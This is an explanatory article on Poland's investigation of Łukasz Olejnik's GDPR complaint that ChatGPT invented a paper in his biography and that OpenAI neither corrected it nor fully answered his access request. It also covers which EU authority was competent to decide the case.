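# The Polish data protection authority's investigation of ChatGPT

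## What did Łukasz Olejnik ask OpenAI for, and why did he complain?

In August 2023 Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, complained to Poland's data protection authority about OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had produced a biography of him that gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers, and OpenAI had told him it could not correct the error. Olejnik had also asked what information about him the company held and used, including to train its models. After more than two months of email, he still did not have an answer he considered adequate.

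### The law, the authority and the complainant

The complaint is based on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR (RODO in Polish). It governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. This includes public information, such as a list of someone's publications. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data. Olejnik says OpenAI is the controller for ChatGPT.

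Each EU country has an authority that enforces the GDPR. Poland's is the president of the Personal Data Protection Office in Warsaw (UODO, from its Polish initials), who acts through the office, according to a guide to the regulator by noyb, a privacy organisation that files many GDPR complaints itself. The president decides complaints from individuals and can order a company to comply or fine it. Lomas (2023), in *Poland*, a TechCrunch report on Olejnik's case, put the maximum fine at 4% of a company's global annual turnover.

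Olejnik relied mainly on two rights. The right of access, in Article 15, lets a person ask a controller whether it is processing data about them. If it is, the person can have a copy of the data along with an explanation of the processing. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 15* lists what the explanation has to cover:

- the purposes of the processing and the categories of data
- who receives the data, and how long the controller keeps them
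- the person's other rights, including the right to complain
- where the data came from, if not from the person
- any automated decision-making

Under the right to rectification in Article 16, a person can have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed.

Olejnik knew the GDPR unusually well. His King's College London staff profile, *Dr Lukasz Olejnik*, lists a doctorate in computer science from the French research institute INRIA and a master's degree in information technology law from Edinburgh. He advised the International Committee of the Red Cross on cyberwarfare and served on the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. He has also given technical advice to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint,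 and human dignity*, his account of the case, Olejnik wrote that he had followed the GDPR since the early 2010s and had never filed a complaint under it before.

### What ChatGPT wrote

Olejnik had asked ChatGPT for his own biography. Much of the result was unobjectionable, such as its description of him as a researcher on web browsing history, online tracking and privacy. As an example of his work, it cited a co-authored 2020 paper titled "What Web Browser History Tells Us About User Activity and Privacy". Both the title and the date were wrong, as Olejnik's Warsaw lawyer, Maciej Gawronski, told UODO in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023). Another passage credited Olejnik with several articles that he had not written.

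Gawronski did not identify the real paper behind the error. A plausible candidate is *Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace* (2012), by Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc, which examined the browsing histories of 368,284 internet users and found that 69% of them had a unique history. If so, ChatGPT got the subject right but invented the other details.

OpenAI explained to Olejnik that this can happen because ChatGPT works by "predicting and outputting the next most likely word", which is not always the accurate one. In training, a language model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting how a passage continues. It can memorise some passages, but it does not keep a file on each person with a list of publications to consult. When asked for a paper by a researcher on browser privacy, it assembles a title word by word from the kinds of words that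 appear in such titles. Each word is a reasonable guess from the ones before it, but the finished title may not belong to any paper, and the year, which is predicted the same way, may also be wrong.

This can also make errors harder to correct. Someone can find and overwrite a wrong entry in an ordinary database, but there may be no entry to overwrite when a model generates a false title on request. A company can still add a filter around the model to catch certain words, which is roughly the remedy OpenAI later offered.

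Olejnik also asked ChatGPT for his gender, and it answered that he was male. When he asked how it had worked this out, it said it had analysed photos and biographical information from several sources. Gawronski presented this to UODO as a description of the actual process, and Olejnik cited the exchange as a sign of profiling by unclear means. The exchange is weak evidence of such profiling, because ChatGPT generates explanations of its answers in the same way as any other text, and a plausible explanation does not show that it analysed any photos.

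### The correspondence, March to June 2023

In his first email to OpenAI, on 27 March 2023, Olejnik asked the company to correct the biography, pointing out that the title and date were wrong. He also requested all the information it had about him, citing Article 15, Article 14 (what a controller must tell people when it got their data from somewhere else) and Article 12 (how a controller must deal with such requests). He wanted the data linked to his user account, "but also the external data that you used", though the part of the email that Gawronski quotes does not contain the words "training data". He also asked for the "logic involved" in any automatic processing.

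OpenAI's main reply came on 18 April. On the biography, it said that it was working to improve accuracy and that it warned users, in ChatGPT and in its terms of use, that answers might be false. It said it could not change the statement he had flagged but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name, and asked whether he wanted that.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had already imposed a block when it offered one on 18 April. According to Gawronski, OpenAI had said in an earlier message that it regarded the request as fulfilled, because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained Olejnik's name. Gawronski neither dates nor quotes this message, but elsewhere in the complaint he treats the block as a fact and objects that Olejnik never asked for it. If the block was already in place, OpenAI had little reason to offer one in April. The measures also differ slightly, since the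 earlier one stops answers to questions that mention Olejnik and the April one keeps his name out of the answers. Olejnik's own account mentions an attempt to "comply" by blocking, and Lomas reported the same sequence as Gawronski, but both versions come from Olejnik's side. OpenAI may have imposed a block that whoever wrote in April did not know about, or the first message may have described a measure that OpenAI could take but had not yet taken. Gawronski attached the full correspondence to the complaint, so UODO should be able to tell.

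On access, OpenAI attached a PDF with the title "OpenAI Data Subject Access Request Response". Its headings followed Article 15 fairly closely: purposes, categories of data, recipients, retention period, sources, automated decisions, transfers and the person's rights. A separate part explained how Olejnik could get copies of his data, and it listed these kinds:

- account name and information
- billing information
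- IP address
- chat history and login data
- files he had uploaded
- messages to the support department
- activity in OpenAI's forums

Everything on that list is data OpenAI would hold about Olejnik as a customer, not text about him that the company might have gathered from the web to train a model. The document had only one sentence about sources, which said that OpenAI obtains data sets from publicly available sources such as the internet and from third parties it has vetted.

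Olejnik wrote back the next day, 19 April, and asked for more detail, including the categories of data, where OpenAI had got them and who received them.

In its reply of 6 May, OpenAI wrote that it "does process any personal data using automated decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects. It then said that Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, did not apply because a person types the prompt and so a human is always involved. The two statements contradict each other. OpenAI probably left out a "not", since "does process any" is barely grammatical without one, and it later corrected the statement to say that it makes no such decisions.

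Gawronski's English text adds to the confusion by giving the events in two different orders. In the section on facts, OpenAI first affirms automated processing and then withdraws the statement. In the legal argument, OpenAI first denies automated processing and then affirms it. The second passage breaks off after the words for "what is more" in the Polish original, *Skarga na niezgodne z prawem przetwarzanie danych osobowych* (2023), which suggests a drafting slip. The underlying point still mattered to Olejnik, because OpenAI cited the absence of automated decisions as its reason for not giving him the "logic involved".

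The 6 May email also linked to a list of sub-processors, the outside firms that handle data on OpenAI's behalf, and to a page on additional data controls. In its last message, on 7 June, OpenAI answered further questions from Olejnik with general information about how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked, sources of personal data, and its affiliated companies.

OpenAI responded to the access request more than once, but Olejnik complained about what the replies left out. The company acknowledged that its training data included personal data. It said that it did not use this data to identify people or remember information about them, and that it was trying to reduce the amount. But according to Gawronski's account of the correspondence, OpenAI never told Olejnik whether the training data included data about him, gave him no copy of any such data, and left training out of its lists of data categories and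 recipients. Whether the GDPR required more is the main legal question in the case. Nearly everything public about the exchange comes from Olejnik and his lawyer. Lomas asked OpenAI about the complaint but had received no response when her report appeared.

### The complaint of 29 August 2023

GP Partners, Gawronski's firm, took the case without charge. The Polish text of the complaint is dated 25 August and the English version 29 August. Gawronski later used the second date, and Lomas reported on 30 August that Olejnik had filed the complaint the day before. The 17-page complaint names OpenAI OpCo, LLC, of San Francisco. Although OpenAI had an office in Ireland, Gawronski addressed the complaint to the Polish regulator instead of the Irish one, reasoning that Poland could decide the case alone.

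He made three requests of UODO's president:

1. open administrative proceedings on OpenAI's processing of Olejnik's data;
2. order OpenAI to honour Olejnik's rights of access and rectification;
3. require OpenAI to hand over its data protection impact assessment for ChatGPT.

An impact assessment is a controller's written analysis of the risks that its data processing poses to people. The GDPR requires one before the processing starts when those risks are likely to be high. Gawronski wanted OpenAI's assessment to include its version history, so that the authority could see what the company had changed and when. This third request concerned more than Olejnik's biography, since the document would cover how ChatGPT handles personal data in general.

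Gawronski did not ask for a fine, which fits his follow-up letter to UODO three months later, *OpenAI GDPR Complaint supplement* (2023). He wrote there that Olejnik cared more about better protection in future than about a finding of past violations. UODO can still impose a fine on its own initiative.

The formal list of alleged breaches is as follows:

| Provision | What it requires | Allegation |
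|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Lawful, fair and transparent processing | OpenAI processed Olejnik's data unlawfully, unfairly and without transparency |
| Articles 12 and 15 | Access to one's data, with clear information about the processing | OpenAI answered the access request improperly |
| Articles 12 and 16 | Correction of inaccurate data | OpenAI did not correct the biography |
| Article 25(1) | Data protection by design: safeguards built in from the planning stage | OpenAI ignored the principle when it created and released ChatGPT |

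In the body of the complaint, Gawronski also argues that OpenAI breached Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, which obliges a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. He argues that the inability to correct errors is a feature of the whole system, not a one-off. But he leaves the provision out of the formal list at both the start and the end of the complaint.

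On 20 September, the Personal Data Protection Office announced in *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023) that it was handling the case. Olejnik wrote that he would be delighted to finally get proper information about how OpenAI processed his data, and wondered whether the company was able to provide it.

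## Did OpenAI's answers meet the GDPR?

OpenAI's answers probably did not fully meet the GDPR. Its position is weakest on access, because it told Olejnik about his customer account but very little about the text it had used to train its models. The law also favours Olejnik on correction, but it is less clear what OpenAI could have done for him in 2023. OpenAI was probably right that it did not owe him an explanation of the "logic involved", although it gave a poor reason.

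The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national data protection authorities coordinate, issued much of the guidance on these questions after the complaint. Its ChatGPT taskforce published preliminary findings in May 2024. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint described them as a "common denominator" among the authorities, so they may leave out points on which the authorities disagreed. In December, the EDPB issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which deals with AI models in general.

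### What data about Olejnik did OpenAI have?

Apart from the data in his account, OpenAI could have been processing data about Olejnik in its training text, the model it trained on that text, and ChatGPT's answers.

The training text is the simplest case, because a web page about Olejnik contains personal data and copying it counts as processing. Gawronski argued that OpenAI must have made a copy, because ChatGPT was still using data that ended in 2021. His argument doesn't show that OpenAI still had the copy, since a trained model can run without its training text. But OpenAI kept its training datasets and still uses them, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). That inquiry, conducted with three provincial regulators, covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT ran on when Olejnik complained.

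ChatGPT's answers are also personal data when they are about an identifiable person. This includes false answers, since the GDPR's right to rectification lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model itself contains personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concludes that language models store none. Before training, software cuts text into fragments called tokens and turns them into numbers. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The Commissioner sees this as a pattern in the language, unlike an IP address or a vehicle number, which is meant to identify a particular person or thing. Researchers have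 extracted training data from models, but the Commissioner does not consider such attacks a realistic way of identifying people, because they take too much work and may be illegal.

The argument from tokens is not very convincing. The letters in a printed biography mean nothing individually either, but the text as a whole can still yield facts about a person. The EDPB took roughly this approach. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of getting those data out, by deliberate extraction or through queries, is insignificant using any means someone is reasonably likely to use. It wrote that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that the output may be inaccurate because the model has inferred it statistically.

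That fits Olejnik's biography quite well. ChatGPT correctly described him as a researcher on browsing history and online tracking. Unless his question supplied those details, they probably came from the model's training text, and he obtained them without attacking the model. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), also said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

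Even the view most favourable to OpenAI in this disagreement does not defeat most of Olejnik's claims. The Hamburg Commissioner also wrote that people keep their rights over data used in training, and discussed the example of a chatbot that gives a user false information about that user. The user can demand access and rectification for at least the chatbot's input and output.

### Access

Article 15 first requires a controller to confirm whether it is processing a person's data. By Gawronski's account, OpenAI did this only for Olejnik's customer data. Its statement that the training text contained some personal data doesn't establish whether the text contained his.

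OpenAI could have argued that finding Olejnik's data was impractical, since the datasets are enormous and other people share his name. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller can decline an access request if it shows that it cannot identify the person in its data, unless the person supplies information that lets it do so. OpenAI may have been hinting at this argument when it said that it does not use training data to identify people. But nothing in Gawronski's account suggests that OpenAI relied on Article 11 or tried a search, and Olejnik could have helped it search by sending the addresses of his web pages and papers.

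The taskforce gave OpenAI a partial defence. Article 14 requires companies to give people information unprompted, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary of the taskforce report by the law firm William Fry, notes that companies that scrape the web may be able to use this exception. OpenAI could rely on it in response to Olejnik's request under Article 14. Article 15, which covers information people ask for, has no equivalent exception, so the defence does not excuse an incomplete answer to a request.

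The GDPR requires "any available information" about the sources of personal data, and OpenAI gave Olejnik one sentence. Gawronski said it should at least have named the third parties and the categories of source. Canadian law is different, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's public explanations. The Office did not expect a list of every source, but it wanted people to be able to understand that an old blog or forum post might be in the training data. OpenAI agreed to explain this. The Canadian investigation also found that OpenAI had obtained data from media outlets and a stock image vendor, among others, so it evidently could have told Olejnik more.

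**Recipients.** Olejnik had explicitly asked for specific recipients, but OpenAI first listed only categories, such as service providers and affiliates. In January 2023, two months before Olejnik's first email, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in case C-154/21 that a controller must give the actual identity of the recipients unless it cannot identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

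OpenAI's later link to a list of sub-processors was a better answer than Gawronski allows. He treats sub-processors and recipients as different, but Article 4(9) defines a recipient as anyone to whom the data are disclosed, "whether a third party or not", which includes firms that process data on a company's behalf. The list still did not show which of those firms had received Olejnik's data, and it omitted other kinds of recipient. Gawronski adds that ChatGPT's users are recipients too, because anyone who asks about Olejnik may receive data about him. He accepts that OpenAI could identify these users as a category.

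OpenAI said it did not have to explain ChatGPT's logic because a person types each prompt, which it said took ChatGPT outside Article 22 on solely automated decisions. OpenAI misread the article, because the human involvement has to be in the decision. On its reasoning, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee press the button that starts an automatic credit check. The Court of Justice took a stricter view in December 2023, when it held in case C-634/21 that an agency's automated credit score can itself be a solely automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

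OpenAI's conclusion was probably still right. A biography with a wrong paper title is not a decision about Olejnik, and Gawronski does not mention anyone who used it to refuse Olejnik anything. A later judgment, in case C-203/22 in February 2025, probably doesn't help Olejnik for the same reason. The Court held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the controller actually used their data, and that a formula is not enough. The judgment covers what a controller must explain once Article 22 applies, but does not extend the article to a chatbot's biography. The EDPB noted that AI models may fall under Article 22 but went no further. Gawronski used OpenAI's contradictory statements as evidence of poor transparency and did not include Article 22 in his list of breaches.

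### Correction

OpenAI told Olejnik that it could not change the biography but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name. Gawronski called this a restriction of processing, a separate right under Article 18 that Olejnik had not invoked. He did not regard it as erasure either, because OpenAI still had the data.

A block probably does not satisfy Article 16, at least where a correction is feasible. The accuracy principle seems to allow either erasure or correction, and a sentence that ChatGPT no longer generates can't mislead anyone. But Article 16 entitles the person to rectification, which Olejnik requested. A block would also have removed the correct description of his research along with the wrong title, a real loss for a researcher.

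The taskforce did not settle whether OpenAI's answers met the GDPR, including whether it is lawful to offer erasure instead of rectification. It observed that OpenAI suggests people shift "from rectification to erasure" when ChatGPT's complexity makes rectification unfeasible, as quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. The taskforce called it "imperative" that people can exercise their rights easily. According to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, it also acknowledged "factual limits" on how far people can intervene in ChatGPT's processing and asked OpenAI to keep improving.

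The EDPB taskforce was firmer on accuracy. OpenAI argued that it warns users that answers may be wrong. This defence has some merit, because Article 5(1)(d) judges accuracy by the purpose of the processing, and a text generator is not a reference work. According to William Fry, the taskforce accepted that the purpose is to train ChatGPT and not to supply accurate information, but was concerned that users would take made-up answers as fact. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that the warnings are useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

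Gawronski had conceded that the accuracy principle is not absolute. He wrote that a controller does not have to search for errors systematically but does have to respond when someone reports one. This is the better part of his argument, since Olejnik reported a specific error that was easy to check. Yet his formal list of breaches oddly omits the accuracy principle. UODO can find a breach of Article 16 without it, but that finding would concern only Olejnik's request. A finding on accuracy could cover how ChatGPT treats facts about people in general, which is Gawronski's broader point.

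Gawronski points out that some of ChatGPT's errors arise when it generates an answer, not from its training data. Olejnik's non-existent paper looks like one of these, so cleaning the training data probably would not have helped. If the wrong title had come from a web page, OpenAI could have corrected or dropped that page, but the model would have changed only with further training.

Gawronski proposed a module to check and correct ChatGPT's output, for example against a database of corrected results. It should cover at least the errors that people had reported. He believed OpenAI could build this because it could already block content. If OpenAI thought it was impossible, he wrote, the company should consult the regulators, for instance under Article 36 of the GDPR, which covers processing whose high risks a company cannot reduce by itself.

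Correcting a claim is harder than blocking a name, though. A filter can block a name just by recognising it, but to correct a claim it has to recognise the claim in any wording or language and contain the correct replacement. Even if the filter had an entry for the false 2020 paper, ChatGPT could generate a different false title the next day that the entry wouldn't cover.

Giving the model the right facts before it answers would probably work better. The Hamburg Commissioner describes how a chatbot can add material from a database or a web search to the user's prompt. OpenAI could have stored Olejnik's publication list and added it to the prompt whenever someone asked about him. The model might still make mistakes, but it could draw on the real titles. But OpenAI would need a file on everyone who reports an error and some way to check what they say, which is easy for the title of a paper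 and much harder for a disputed accusation.

Researchers have developed ways to edit a single fact by adjusting some of a model's internal numbers, but the edits are not reliable. An edit can work for one phrasing of a question and fail for another, and it can disturb related facts. A large number of edits can damage the model. Methods for making a model "unlearn" someone have a similar weakness, because the information can sometimes be recovered. The Hamburg Commissioner doubts that anyone can make specific adjustments without putting the whole model at risk, and cites an Anthropic experiment that left a chatbot talking only about the Golden Gate Bridge. That experiment is weak evidence about small corrections, because Anthropic deliberately increased the bridge's importance. Correcting the system around a model is easier than correcting the model itself.

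OpenAI said it was "unable to change" the biography, which was roughly true of the model but doubtful for ChatGPT as a whole. The GDPR applies to the whole service, since that is what generates statements about people.

### Transparency and design

Gawronski describes OpenAI's handling of the request as a "facade", with the headings of Article 15 but not the substance. He also relies on Article 12, which requires a controller to make it easy for people to use their rights. OpenAI sent Olejnik links to other pages, and he would often have had to write again through another channel to get a specific answer. OpenAI's silence about the use of his data in training supports the charge of a facade. But Gawronski goes too far when he suggests that OpenAI was intentionally hiding the use of personal data in training. OpenAI had said that its training data included some personal data, and a standard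 reply written for account holders would have left the same gaps.

His claim that the processing was unlawful is also weakly supported. He infers it mostly from how OpenAI handled the request, and does not argue that OpenAI lacked a legal basis under Article 6. Regulators have treated the legal basis as a central question. Much of the EDPB's opinion covers when a company can rely on its "legitimate interests". The processing must be necessary, and people's rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

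The exchange about Olejnik's gender is weak evidence of profiling, since ChatGPT could have inferred his gender from his first name. The answer was still his personal data, however ChatGPT produced it. UODO would need OpenAI's technical documentation to show profiling, so it has good reason to ask for the impact assessment.

The argument about design is more substantial. Article 25(1) requires safeguards both when processing is planned and while it is under way. Gawronski argues that OpenAI released a system that could not correct errors about people, accepted this, and in effect tested it on the public. The Canadian findings give him some support. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had never assessed the general accuracy of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 said about individuals. In its own tests on subjects such as history and science, GPT-4 was 70 to 80% accurate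 and GPT-3.5 averaged 19 percentage points lower. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had not met accuracy requirements, but they were applying Canadian statutes, not Article 25.

OpenAI's best reply is that Article 25 takes account of the state of the art and the cost of implementation, and in 2022 nobody had a reliable way to correct individual facts in a language model. That might excuse the lack of a perfect correction tool, but it is a weaker excuse for not measuring the problem, or for having no procedure between leaving an error in place and suppressing someone's name. The EDPB's opinion on AI models called data protection by design an "essential safeguard" but did not analyse what it requires. According to UODO (2026), its president, Mirosław Wróblewski, stressed the importance of documented assessments at every stage, from a model's design to its use, at a January 2026 webinar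 on the opinion where OpenAI was also represented.

### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI has changed its wording on corrections. The privacy policy that Gawronski quoted in 2023 warned that "we may not be able to correct inaccuracies in every case" and offered removal instead. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, drops that warning and invites people to request "a correction or removal", which OpenAI will consider "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". It still doesn't promise that someone in Olejnik's position would get a correction. The policy also now links to a notice on people's rights over internet data used for training, the subject that OpenAI's replies to Olejnik mostly avoided.

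OpenAI also told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it was retiring GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that it had a new tool to mask identifying details in training data. The tool is supposed to keep information about public figures when it may be of public interest. Masking should reduce how much ChatGPT can say about private individuals, but it does not correct errors, and it is unclear whether the tool would treat a published researcher as a public figure.

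In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The proposal would also let controllers refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. OpenAI would find it hard to use that exception against Olejnik, who wanted to know what the company was doing with his data. As published, the proposal would not change Article 16 or the accuracy principle, so it would not settle whether OpenAI can block a name instead of correcting what ChatGPT says.

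## Which authority could decide the case, and how did regulators coordinate?

Poland's authority, UODO, was probably entitled to handle the complaint when Olejnik filed it in August 2023, because OpenAI apparently made its decisions about ChatGPT in the United States, not in an EU office. On 15 February 2024, OpenAI's Irish company became the provider of ChatGPT in Europe. Under the EDPB's guidance, UODO should probably have passed the undecided case to Ireland's authority at that point. A court in Rome read the guidance this way in another case against OpenAI, but its ruling doesn't bind Poland and some scholars think it is wrong.

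### How the one-stop-shop works

ChatGPT has users in every EU country, so OpenAI could in principle face a separate investigation in each one. The GDPR's one-stop-shop is meant to avoid this by giving a company one lead authority for its cross-border processing. It works as follows:

1. Under Article 55, each authority is competent in its own country.
2. Article 56 overrides this for cross-border processing. Processing is cross-border if a company carries it out through establishments in several EU countries, or through a single one while substantially affecting people in more than one country.
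3. The authority where the company has its main or only EU establishment becomes the lead authority.
4. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including the one that received the complaint. They can object to the draft.
5. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that an establishment has to be a real and stable operation, so registering a company is not enough. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company processes personal data, and can get those decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment instead. A company with no main establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and any national authority can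 act against it, as the law firm Wiggin notes.

The other authorities can influence the result. Poland was among the countries that objected to a draft decision on WhatsApp by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close*. The EDPB made the DPC raise the fine significantly, to €225 million in 2021.

### The position in August 2023

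OpenAI had incorporated OpenAI Ireland Ltd on 24 March 2023, five months before the complaint, and its privacy policy mentioned an Irish unit. Gawronski argued that the one-stop-shop did not apply despite this unit, because OpenAI in the United States decided how ChatGPT processed personal data.

His precedent was the January 2019 decision by the French authority, the CNIL, to fine Google €50 million. Google had its European headquarters in Dublin, but the CNIL found that the Irish company had no power to decide on the processing in question. It concluded that Google had no lead authority and that the French authority could decide the case itself. France's highest administrative court upheld the decision in 2020.

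The comparison works well for August 2023 because OpenAI had a much smaller presence in Ireland than Google and opened its Dublin office only in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. The EDPB later took the same approach as the CNIL, which had asked for its opinion. In Opinion 04/2024, adopted on 13 February 2024, the EDPB concluded that a company's central administration in the EU is its main establishment only if it takes the decisions on processing and can implement them. The one-stop-shop requires evidence that an EU office has both powers, according to a Privacy World summary.

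Gawronski cited Article 3(2) to explain why the GDPR applied to OpenAI, but the text he quoted is the test in Article 3(1), which covers processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU. Article 3(2) covers companies without an EU establishment that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

The slip probably doesn't affect whether the GDPR applies, since OpenAI offered ChatGPT to people in the EU. But Article 3(2) would have suited his argument better, because relying on the Irish unit invited the reply that it was OpenAI's single EU establishment and that Ireland should therefore lead. He would have had to answer that an office can bring a company under the GDPR without taking the decisions that the one-stop-shop depends on. That answer is reasonable, and the CNIL's decision supports it.

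Gawronski also cited EDPB guidance on reporting data breaches, which states that the "mere presence of a representative" in an EU country does not trigger the one-stop-shop. A representative is a contact that a company outside the EU generally has to appoint if it has no establishment in the EU. He described OpenAI's Irish unit as both a representative and an organisational unit, but the guidance supports his argument only if the unit was a representative.

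The Google case also does not settle what happens when a company moves its decision-making to the EU while a case is pending, because Google made its Irish company the controller for European users only the day after the CNIL's decision.

### The ChatGPT taskforce

OpenAI had no lead authority, so several national authorities could investigate the same service and reach different conclusions. The EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023 to reduce this risk. Two weeks earlier, Italy's authority, the Garante, had temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data, and the EDPB had just discussed that action. Advanced Television's *EDPB ChatGPT taskforce* (2023) quotes the EDPB as wanting the group to "foster cooperation and to exchange information on possible enforcement actions".

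The EDPB made the mandate more specific on 16 January 2024. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), the group was to:

- exchange information about the authorities' contacts with OpenAI and their enforcement work
- help them coordinate what they said publicly about it
- quickly identify the issues on which they needed a common approach

The taskforce also drew up a common list of questions about ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. Authorities that ask OpenAI the same questions can compare its answers and duplicate less work. The taskforce published the questionnaire with its report, and William Fry suggested that other companies could use it as a compliance checklist.

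The taskforce had no power to decide a national case. Its report did not prejudge each authority's own analysis, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). UODO could therefore use the taskforce's views on accuracy, but it had to make its own findings about Olejnik's biography.

There is no published account of what UODO contributed to the taskforce, or of whether it sent OpenAI the common questions.

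### What changed on 15 February 2024

OpenAI emailed its users that, from 15 February 2024, its Irish company would provide ChatGPT in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and be the controller for customers there. The DPC formally notified OpenAI that day that it recognised the Irish company as its EU establishment, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). William Fry dates the company's creation to the same day, but the company was already nearly eleven months old and only its role changed.

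The EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) had already covered pending cases in this situation. The French and Swedish authorities had asked when an authority's competence becomes fixed, and suggested several possible moments, from the receipt of a complaint to the final decision. The EDPB chose the final decision. If a company creates a main establishment in an EU country before then, "every pending proceeding" goes to that country's authority, which becomes the lead.

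The EDPB gave practical reasons for this. The new lead authority can enforce its decision because the company is on its territory. The date of a final decision is also easy to establish, which reduces the risk that two authorities claim a case or that none does.

On this reading, UODO should have sent Olejnik's complaint to the Irish DPC in February 2024. The steps UODO had already taken would have stayed valid, and the DPC could have used its evidence. UODO could also have objected to the DPC's draft decision. If the authorities had agreed to reject the complaint, UODO would have issued the rejection under Article 60(8), so Olejnik could have challenged it in a Polish court.

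UODO's most promising ground for keeping the case was to dispute that OpenAI Ireland was really the main establishment. The EDPB requires a company to prove that such a move is real and has a lasting purpose, partly to stop companies from choosing their regulator. Authorities can challenge a company's claim and demand information about it, according to JD Supra's summary of Opinion 04/2024. Making the Irish company the controller for European customers does not show who decides how to train the models, and training was much of what Olejnik complained about. If staff in San Francisco still made those decisions, Gawronski's argument from the Google case could still have applied after the move. But UODO would have needed evidence about OpenAI's internal decisions, and it would have been contradicting the DPC. The EDPB can settle such disagreements under Article 65.

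UODO could also have tried to rely on Article 56(2), which lets an authority handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country. This would not have been a secure basis. Olejnik's request concerned one person, but OpenAI's difficulty in correcting what ChatGPT says affects people everywhere, and the lead authority can decide to take even a case that qualifies.

Finally, UODO could have argued that OpenAI's infringements ended before the move. The EDPB wrote that its 2019 opinion "mainly" concerned infringements that last for some time, which arguably leaves finished ones with the original authority. Three months after the move, the taskforce's report still described the national investigations as ongoing and included a footnote on infringements of a "continuing" nature, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

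This argument would be hard to use in Olejnik's case. The EDPB defines a continuing infringement as an act or omission that lasts over a period of time. OpenAI sent its replies in the spring of 2023, but if it owed Olejnik a correction and a fuller answer then, it presumably still owed them in February 2024. The alleged release of ChatGPT without proper safeguards is easier to treat as a finished infringement, although Article 25 also applies while processing continues.

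### Italy kept its case and lost in court

The Garante relied on the distinction between finished and continuing infringements. It imposed its ban on 30 March 2023, after a breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It conditionally suspended the ban on 11 April and kept investigating. It began formal enforcement proceedings on 26 January 2024, less than three weeks before the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland.

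The Garante sent Ireland its documents on infringements that it considered ongoing, and kept the rest. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, dates the fine to 20 December. ADVANT Nctm lists the Garante's findings:

- OpenAI had not notified it of the data breach.
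- OpenAI lacked a legal basis for training its models.
- Its privacy policy did not inform people properly.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run an earlier information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

These findings overlap only partly with Olejnik's complaint. Both cases involve transparency and data protection by design, but the Garante applied the design requirement to age checks, and its findings did not include a failure to correct errors or answer an access request.

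OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, including whether the GDPR applied to it under Article 3(2). In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, including the campaign. It considered only the first ground, that the Garante was no longer competent. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, which in principle is now for the DPC to decide.

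The judge held that the word "mainly" in the EDPB's opinion describes the typical case and does not exclude finished infringements. Under the Garante's approach, a court would also have to examine the alleged infringement just to determine which authority could investigate it. The Garante had argued that the law in force at the time of the infringement should apply, but the court replied that the law had stayed the same and only the facts had changed. The court split the costs because the issues were new, PPC Land reports.

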